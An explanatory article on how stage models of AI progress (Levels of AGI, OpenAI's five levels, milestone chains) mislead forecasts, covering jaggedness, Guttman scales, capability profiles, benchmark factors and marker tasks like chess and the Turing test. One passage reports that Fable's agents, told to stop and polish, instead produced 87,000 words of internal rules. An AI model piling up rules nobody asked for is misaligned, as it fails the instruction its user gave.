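# Forecasting errors from treating AI progress as a sequence of discrete stages

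## What stage models of AI progress say and what they assume

A stage model divides progress in artificial intelligence (AI) into ordered levels, each with a set of abilities expected to arrive together. The best-known version has three levels. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence surpasses them at nearly everything. Forecasters predict when AI will reach such levels, companies tie safety measures to them, and some laws and contracts use similar thresholds to decide when an obligation begins.

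Real systems improve less evenly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. This unevenness, relative to the human pattern of abilities, is usually called jaggedness. It makes forecasting a whole stage as a single event unreliable, because some of the expected abilities may appear years early and others may still be missing when the stage is declared. A safety rule that waits for the stage can then take effect too late. Whether a particular stage model leads to these mistakes depends on its claims, which are rather different across the models in use.

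### The main stage models

The boundaries between the three levels are vague, and people who use the model draw them in different places. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Under these definitions, AlphaFold is still narrow AI because it excels in only one field, even though it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists.

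*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Google DeepMind, introduced a finer scheme that sorts systems into a grid by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is either narrow or general. The examples below show how the paper filled the grid in September 2023, but they use the later name for Level 4, which was originally called "Virtuoso".

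| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none yet |
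| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

A general system qualifies for a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging because they performed below that level on most other tasks, including mathematics.

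In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a different scale, with five levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists them in order as chatbots, "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that does the work of an entire organisation. Executives placed the company at the first level and close to the second. The scale does not include AGI or superintelligence, and Goldman could not tell which level would count as either. Each of OpenAI's levels describes a new kind of activity, whereas Google DeepMind's levels rank how well a system performs.

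Stage models also appear in forecasting scenarios and in company safety policies. *AI 2027* describes a sequence of milestones from automated programming to superintelligence. In its 2023 policy, the AI developer Anthropic graded danger using AI Safety Levels, which it modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and attached precautions to each.

### Four assumptions

A list of stages can carry up to four claims about the world:

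1. Fixed order: abilities arrive in the same sequence in every system.
2. Joint arrival: the abilities that belong to one stage appear at about the same time.
3. Sharp boundary: a system is either in the stage or outside it, and observers can tell which.
4. Consequences at the boundary: the benefits and dangers of a stage begin when a system enters it.

None of these implies the others. For example, abilities could come in a strict order with ten years between each, or they could arrive together and have no effect for a decade because nobody uses them. Stage models differ in which of these they assume.

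| Model | Fixed order | Joint arrival | Sharp boundary | Consequences at the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence, in everyday use | yes | yes | usually | usually |
| Levels of AGI | no | no | partly | partly |
| OpenAI's five levels | yes | left open | left open | left open |
| Milestone chains | yes | no | yes, for each milestone | partly |
| Company safety levels | partly | no | yes, by decision | duties begin there |

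*Levels of AGI* is the least rigid about abilities. Morris and colleagues expected uneven performance and asked developers to document the mixture of levels in each model. They also left open the order in which systems acquire skills, but worried that a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. The boundaries between levels are less exact than the percentiles suggest, because a system has to reach the percentile on "most" tasks and nobody has fixed that share. Morris and colleagues guessed that it would be very high but probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, also finds the mapping from percentiles to levels underspecified. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality in several levels. According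 to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid in *Levels of AGI* treats generality as all or nothing.

The 2023 scheme comes closer to ordinary stage thinking when it addresses consequences. It links Expert AGI with economic disruption and job displacement, and places many of the most extreme risks at the two levels above. It makes an exception for particular tasks, where a system's local strengths may make greater autonomy workable. The 2026 paper on jaggedness, by Morris and colleagues, goes further by reinterpreting an AGI level as a capability floor, the level that a system reaches on all abilities including its weakest, with spikes of higher ability above it. They argue that highly uneven systems could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. But the floor still matters in their account, because a model with too little memory or planning skill probably has limited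 effects, even if it is very good at mathematics.

OpenAI's ladder depends much more on the order of its stages. OpenAI used it to measure its own general-purpose models, and for those the order has some logic. An agent that cannot solve problems is of little use, so reasoning plausibly comes before useful action. A fixed order is most believable when one ability is needed for the next. If the ladder were meant to cover all AI, AlphaFold would be a counterexample, because it aids scientific discovery without holding a conversation or acting as an agent.

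Joint arrival is most explicit in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes defining levels by "gates". It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result there. The system reaches a level only if it clears that level's threshold in every family. A model that clears the top gate in reasoning and tool use but only the lowest in memory is therefore placed at the lowest level. This definition is consistent and doesn't predict when the separate abilities will appear. However, a reader who sees the low level may wrongly infer that the model's reasoning must be weak too.

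Similarly, a company can use safety levels to set sharp thresholds for its own conduct while believing that the danger rises smoothly, just as a government can set a speed limit while knowing that the risk of a crash rises gradually with speed.

### Fixed order as a Guttman scale

Social scientists use the cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, to state precisely the claim that abilities come in a fixed order. Louis Guttman developed it in the 1940s. Tasks are ordered from easiest to hardest, and the scale holds if every system that passes a task also passes all the easier ones. If it holds, we can tell which tasks a system passed from its total score alone. A system with a score of three, for example, has passed the three easiest tasks and no others.

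This is a strong claim because it rules out most possible patterns of passes and failures. Four tasks allow 16 patterns, and only five fit the scale. With 20 tasks, only 21 of more than a million patterns fit. This strength also makes a level useful, since one number can represent the entire record.

In the following invented example the tasks run from left to right in the order of difficulty for people, and 1 means a pass.

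| System | Add two numbers | Summarise an article | Arrange a trip online | Solve an olympiad mathematics problem | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

System C breaks the scale: it solves the olympiad problem and cannot arrange the trip. The coefficient of reproducibility expresses how well the scale fits:

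coefficient = 1 − (errors ÷ total responses)

Changing one of the 16 responses, in C's row, would restore the pattern. Counting this as one error gives a coefficient of 1 − 1/16 = 0.94, so the scale passes the conventional minimum of 0.90. But Linacre (2000) points out in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* that the definition of an error is ambiguous. Another way to count errors is to compare C's row with 1, 1, 1, 0, the pattern that its score of three predicts. Two cells then differ, so the coefficient falls to 1 − 2/16 = 0.875 and the scale fails.

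A third possible answer is that the systems follow a fixed order, but not the human one. The standard procedure takes the order of difficulty from the results themselves. Two systems solved the olympiad problem and only one arranged the trip, so the last two columns change places. Every row then fits, and the coefficient is 1. The difference from the human order is decisive for a stage model with "human-level" in its labels, because its users rely on human difficulty to guess what a machine can do. Reordering does not always work, because no order fits both systems if one passes only the trip and the other only the olympiad problem.

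A single violation does not refute a scale. Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos (2026) observe in *Guttman error graphs* that some inconsistency always arises in practice, so researchers ask how much there is. A high coefficient can also mislead. In Linacre's simulations, the coefficient depended on how widely the subjects differed in ability, and reaching 0.90 implied a wide spread. A sample running from a pocket calculator to the newest AI models will therefore look cumulative almost regardless of the details, since the weakest systems fail nearly everything and the strongest pass nearly everything. Comparing leading models from the same year is a harder test of whether abilities are cumulative.

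Developmental psychologists use the same method on children, and one of their studies shows how stages can follow a fixed order even when the skills within a stage don't develop together. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills* tests whether infants pass social tasks in a reliable sequence. Where two tasks were about equally difficult, the researchers merged them and credited an infant who passed either one. The resulting scale had four stages, and a child could enter a stage with half of its skills.

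### Why people use stages, and what OpenAI changed

Stages make a complicated subject easier to discuss. A minister or a company board can plan for "expert-level AI" more readily than for a table of several hundred test scores. Stages also help rivals who distrust each other agree in advance to act when AI reaches a named level. Morris and colleagues cite as their precedent the levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary. The comparison is loose, because those levels describe how a car and its driver divide one job, and AGI covers thousands. Several levels do have an advantage over a single threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits them with making it harder to change the criteria after the fact, although there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels themselves.

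In March 2025, OpenAI publicly dropped part of the stage view of AI progress. The company had once expected a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* instead calls the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". OpenAI thus gave up the sharp boundary and the idea that consequences start there. The paper leaves open whether abilities come in a fixed order, so it does not contradict the five levels from the year before.

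The change affects how developers release models. OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2 over concerns about malicious use, and it now attributes that decision to the discontinuous view, in which developers practice for the arrival of AGI by treating weak systems with disproportionate caution. On the continuous view, they learn to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and studying its use. This conclusion suits a company that sells access to its models, and it does not follow from continuity alone, because continuous progress can still be fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replies that AI progress is still exponential, so anyone who responds only to impacts already visible will respond too late.

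OpenAI has not entirely abandoned boundaries either. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This boundary is easier to defend than a general "human level" because it concerns one ability that could change how fast all the others improve.

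### What a forecast of a stage contains

A full forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution over dates. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2060, leaving 20% for later or never. The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2033. News reports often quote only the median, which hides how wide the distribution is. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median may help decision-makers little.

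Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with clear outcomes. The arrival of AGI is one event with disputed criteria, so by itself it provides almost no evidence about anyone's calibration.

Assuming that abilities arrive together can change such a forecast a great deal. Suppose a stage consists of four abilities, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the four must arrive together, the stage also has a 50% chance. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all four by 2030 is about 6%, and the chance of having at least one is about 94%. Real abilities depend on shared computing power and research methods, so the true figures probably lie between these extremes. Two forecasters who agree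 about every ability can therefore publish very different dates for the stage. Someone who prepares only for the complete set will probably face some of its effects before all four abilities have arrived.

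## How uneven AI abilities are, and how the unevenness is measured

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that machines struggle with some tasks people find easy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with management consultants, gave this unevenness its current name. The frontier is the boundary between the tasks that AI does well and those it does badly. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it.

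### The consulting experiment

The experiment involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise an imaginary chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but only a careful reader of the interviews would find the details that led to the right answer.

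| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Average quality of shoe answers (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Correct brand recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster. The 2023 version of the paper reported a quality gain of more than 40%, which the journal version (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) lowers to 32%. On the brand task, AI reduced the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average. It also made the recommendations, including the wrong ones, more coherent and persuasive, so mistakes would have been harder for a manager to spot.

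The researchers tested the tasks beforehand and adjusted them until GPT-4 could handle one set and not the other. The experiment therefore shows that such pairs of tasks exist and that experienced professionals can misjudge where AI will help them, but it can't be used to estimate how common the pairs are.

### Strengths and gaps in late 2026

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gaps in AI abilities have changed. Mollick, who also worked on the consulting experiment, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which excludes physical work and dealing with other people. By this standard he considers Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

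Some of his tests went very well. With a single prompt, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a games console, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games on the first try. When he told it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the test before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

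新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, adds that Fable wrote a research paper that, on a first reading, exceeded what Mollick expects of a second-year doctoral student. It also describes a project at Anthropic in which Fable led more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and they produced a prototype operating system that starts on a laptop.

The weaknesses Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgment. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was a fifteen-week website with tests, accurate but joyless. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. Fable corrected each problem within minutes but detected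 none of them itself.

Fable also failed to stop at the right point. It directed a group of agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Mollick then told it to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. According to 新智元, the agents responded by setting up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and he is unsure how to interpret some of them. The website might be dull because the model has poor taste or because the user's request was unclear. Still, others also find that the gains depend on the task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rates Fable as no better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

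The kind of unevenness has also changed. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 post in which Mollick called the leading models of the time "Jagged AGI", partly because users often needed expertise to work out where AI was reliable. By November 2026, Mollick no longer saw simple errors or hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) as the main problem. The remaining gaps are therefore harder to describe. They are also harder to measure, because there is no standard human score for judgments such as whether a website is boring.

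### The jaggedness index

For abilities that do have human scores, Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index in their 2026 paper. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a human comparison group, either ordinary adults or experts. For each task, find the group's average score and its standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread.
2. Convert the model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average.
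3. Clip extreme values. If the limit C is 3, a z-score of 8 becomes 3 and a z-score of −5 becomes −3.
4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. This is the index.

In symbols, with z′ for a clipped z-score:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

index = √(average of (z′ − mean of z′)²)

An index of zero means that the gap between the model and the human average is the same on every task. People's abilities are uneven too, but the second step subtracts their average on each task, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people has an index of zero.

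Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a 15-question American mathematics contest for school pupils, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
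| Gemini 2.5 Pro | visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

No score here reaches 3, so clipping changes nothing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mean of the two z-scores is 0.49. Each score is 1.50 away from the mean, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is higher, at 1.38, and the index is lower, at 0.91, so the newer model is both more capable and more even.

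With only two tasks, however, the index is half the gap between their z-scores. If the z-scores are a and b, their mean is (a + b)/2, and each lies |a − b|/2 from it. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 therefore means only that the visual reasoning score moved somewhat closer to the mathematics score. The tests made this likely, because a perfect score in the mathematics contest gives a z-score of only 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to improve there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because the highest possible z-scores on the two tests differ.

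More tasks would help, but the result would then depend on which tasks were chosen. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took ten mathematics tests and one visual test, with the same z-scores as before, its index would drop from 1.50 to 0.87 without any change in the model. The comparison group also affects the result. In the example, the mathematics score compares the model with strong contestants, while the visual score compares it with people in general. Comparing it with ordinary adults on both would probably make it look more jagged.

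Clipping causes a different problem at high levels of ability. If a model has z-scores of 3.5 and 30, both become 3, so the index is zero and the model counts as perfectly smooth. Without clipping, the index would be 13.25. Once every score exceeds C, the index stays at zero no matter how uneven the model is. This could mislead anyone who tracks the index over time, since a steady fall may mean that the gaps are closing or that more scores have hit the limit. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, and also mention a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

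### A profile of ten abilities

The alternative is to keep the scores separate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research on human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

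| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

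The total more than doubled in two years, mostly because of gains in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. But the lowest score stayed at zero, because neither model could form long-term memories from its recent experience. Judging the models by their lowest score, as Morris and colleagues suggest for AGI levels, would miss these gains and show no progress between 2023 and 2025. Someone who follows only the total could instead overestimate progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

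Some weaknesses are hard to see in everyday use because developers work around them. A model that can't store memories can reread a long text each time, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They expected rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Fable's eight-day software project suggests that developers have since raised this limit, through either better workarounds or better memory.

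The profile reveals weaknesses well but doesn't show superhuman strengths, which are often what matters most for safety. Its standard is an educated adult, and GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that solves open research problems can't score any higher in that subject.

### The general capability factor

AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others, which suggests that their skills are less separate than the evidence so far makes them look. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and nearly as high, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

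Researchers summarise such patterns with principal-component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, that captures the most variance between models. It then finds a second component, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. If benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no component would capture much more variance than the others.

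In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, general capability, captured about half of the variance in benchmark scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight on it, and the weights were fairly similar for tests of science, coding, mathematics and games. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models held most of the top scores, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

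*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan and colleagues, had already found that three components explained about 97% of the variance in models' scores on seven benchmarks, and interpreted the first as general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the first component's share at about 80%. It also notes that the components predicted performance on complex tasks outside those benchmarks more accurately than methods based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

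In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compares the factor with *g*, psychologists' term for general intelligence in people. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and a single component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in their scores. The share is often larger in AI models.

| Data | Number of benchmarks | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
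| Ruan and colleagues | 7 | about 80% |
| Epoch AI | several dozen | about 50% |
| Krakauer, all 19 models with complete scores | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, 4 models from September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A Guttman scale has the same problem. Krakauer reduces this effect by grouping models from the same period, and finds that the share fell from 92% to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the last group has only four models, and scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum by then. When every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are small, and that alone lowers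 the correlations.

### Why a common factor and large gaps can both be real

The general factor describes how models differ from one another, and jaggedness describes how models differ from people. An invented example with three generations of a model shows that both can exist together. The numbers are z-scores relative to people.

| Generation | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
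| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |

The two abilities are perfectly correlated, and one component explains 100% of the variance, yet every generation is as jagged as the last. This is because principal-component analysis subtracts the models' average score on each benchmark, which removes any constant gap between machines and people. The jaggedness index subtracts people's average instead, so the gap remains. For the same reason, a weakness that all models share doesn't affect the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so this ability can't contribute to any difference between them.

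A strong general factor is good evidence that abilities improve together, so a forecaster can use it to predict a new model's results on tests it has not yet taken. But the abilities may still reach human level at different times. In the example, the model matches the average person in mathematics in the first generation, but at the same pace it would not do so in visual reasoning until the fourth. If a generation takes a year, someone who dates the stage "human-level AI" by mathematics will predict human-level visual reasoning three years too early.

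The factor accounts for only half of the variance in Epoch AI's data, although some of the rest is noise. It also covers only what benchmarks test, and none of the benchmarks with the largest weights measures whether a model can identify when its own work is dull.

### Whether the unevenness will last

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) highlights a remark by Mollick, who wonders, "a bit anxiously", how long the phase of Jagged AGI will last. The answer depends partly on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores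 would look almost the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would need less of this data if skills transferred easily between areas. It isn't conclusive, because specialised training may also improve other skills.

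A related explanation is the way developers train models. A computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct, so a model can practise such tasks millions of times with feedback on each attempt. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may increase jaggedness, and that more or different data in the earlier, general phase of training may reduce it, but they tested neither idea. Krakauer's finding that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived fits the explanation, though four models are very weak evidence.

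Fable's record only partly fits the idea that training favours tasks a computer can check. As the idea predicts, Fable got a keyboard game working on the first try but failed to notice that its poetry course was tedious. But it also wrote a good business plan, which a computer can't easily check either. It fixed the course within minutes of Mollick's complaints, so it could evidently do better work but didn't recognise the need for it without help. Better training in reviewing its own work might remove this gap without any new ability in writing or design.

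People who expect the unevenness to be temporary can point to possible improvements in how AI systems learn. Morris and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever abilities it lacked, although they expect that abilities will probably stay uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a memory module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. If this worked, it would raise the lowest score in their profile and might help with every job that takes weeks to learn.

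Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it can suddenly open up entire categories of ability. This is one of the better arguments for thinking in stages, because if one weakness blocks many tasks, they will become possible at about the same time once it is gone, even if the skills behind them developed years apart. In that case, a forecaster would do better to watch that weakness than the average score.

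Since 2023, AI's weaknesses seem to have shifted to different abilities rather than disappeared. Typical failures in 2023 were basic arithmetic errors and invented facts, while the gaps Mollick found in 2026 were in taste and knowing when to stop. This is compatible with either view of the long run. Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, which is to build a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and see whether the general factor predicts the results. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because they don't know what is in the training data. If the contingent view is right, models can still improve at almost everything as long as developers keep paying for the data and computing power. The gaps would then last longest in abilities that few customers will pay for.

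## Inferring a whole stage from one task

A marker task is a single task whose solution forecasters take as a sign that a whole stage has arrived. Chess, conversation and famous mathematical problems have all served this purpose. The reasoning often has three steps:

1. People need many other abilities to do the task, so a machine that does it will have them too.
2. Those abilities together make up human-level AI, which is, say, 30 years away.
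3. The task is therefore also about 30 years away.

Suppose a system then solves the task after three years but lacks most of the other abilities. The forecaster's date for the task was 27 years too late. A forecaster who still believes step 1 will now expect the other abilities too early, because the solution seems to prove that human-level AI has nearly arrived.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on step 1:

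odds of wide ability after the solution = odds before × P(solution if ability is wide) ÷ P(solution if ability is narrow)

A forecaster might give a 10% chance that the best AI system has broad ability, and think such a system would solve the marker task 90% of the time. If a narrow system would solve it only 1% of the time, seeing the task solved raises the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 91%. If a narrow system would solve it 30% of the time, the estimate rises only to 25%. Before any machine has done the task, forecasters can easily set the narrow system's success rate near 1%, because every known solver is a person.

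### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter considered whether a chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought programs might one day do so, but that they would be generally intelligent rather than mere chess programs. They would be as temperamental as people and might prefer to talk about poetry. He gave no date, but his view implied that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess.

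In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and it could not discuss poetry or anything else. Hofstadter had already concluded in 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, that chess required less thought than he had believed. He therefore avoided the mistake of expecting a program that won at chess to have other abilities too.

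People often accuse sceptics of "moving the goalposts" when they stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence once AI can do it. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* defends this practice, arguing that only a working chess program could show that chess doesn't need general intelligence, so it was reasonable to revise the test afterwards. The defence is fair when the program's method is visibly narrow, as Deep Blue's was, but weaker when a general system does the task, because the sceptic then has to identify an ability the system still lacks.

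### "AI-complete" problems and the Turing test

In the 1980s, AI researchers began to call a problem "AI-complete" if they thought that solving it would require solving all of AI. Typical examples were understanding language and interpreting images. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. To show that a problem in NP is NP-complete, a theorist proves that every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them.

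The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", but nobody has proved that AI tasks can be converted into one another the way NP-complete problems can. For example, there is no known way to turn cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen into a French translation problem. Calling a task AI-complete was a guess about its difficulty, though the term implied a proof.

The Turing test has a better claim to represent a whole stage, since a judge can ask a machine about any subject that people can discuss in writing. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, computers would do well enough that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. His prediction was about 25 years too early. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes five-minute tests in which judges chatted with a person and a machine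 at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the persona.

The effect of the persona suggests that the Turing test partly measures acting, and the test leaves out abilities that five minutes of chat don't require. In their ability profile, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5, a stronger model from later that year, a score of zero for storing long-term memories. A longer test would be a better marker. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor chose two-hour interviews for their 2002 bet on whether a computer would pass by 2029.

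Language turned out to be a much better marker of broader ability than chess. The models that learned to converse also learned to translate, summarise and write programs, mostly from the same training. The researchers who called language AI-complete were wrong that it required every other ability, but it was connected to many of them.

### Moravec's paradox and his robots

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level than acquire a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, arises because evolution has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are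 not especially good at it.

Eleven years later, in *Robot*, Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots. He based their dates on when he expected affordable computers to match his estimates of the processing power of various brains.

| Generation | Expected date | Comparable to | Main new ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2010 | lizard | general perception, movement and handling of objects |
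| 2 | 2020 | mouse | learning from experience |
| 3 | 2030 | monkey | modelling the world |
| 4 | 2040 | human | reasoning |

Moravec's ladder puts reasoning last, as in evolution, although his paradox implies that reasoning should be comparatively easy for machines. By 2026, AI could reason well enough to prove famous theorems, while handling everyday objects, which the ladder had scheduled for 2010, was still a research problem in the mid-2020s. Someone who waited for good lizard-like robots before worrying about human-level reasoning would have had no warning.

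Moravec was more careful than the table suggests. He expected other AI researchers to develop powerful reasoning programs separately while robots slowly caught up in perception, and he expected the fourth generation to combine the two. His forecast therefore allowed reasoning to come early. The animal labels make this easy to miss, because readers naturally assume that a machine below the level of a monkey can't do mathematics.

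### Radiologists and drivers

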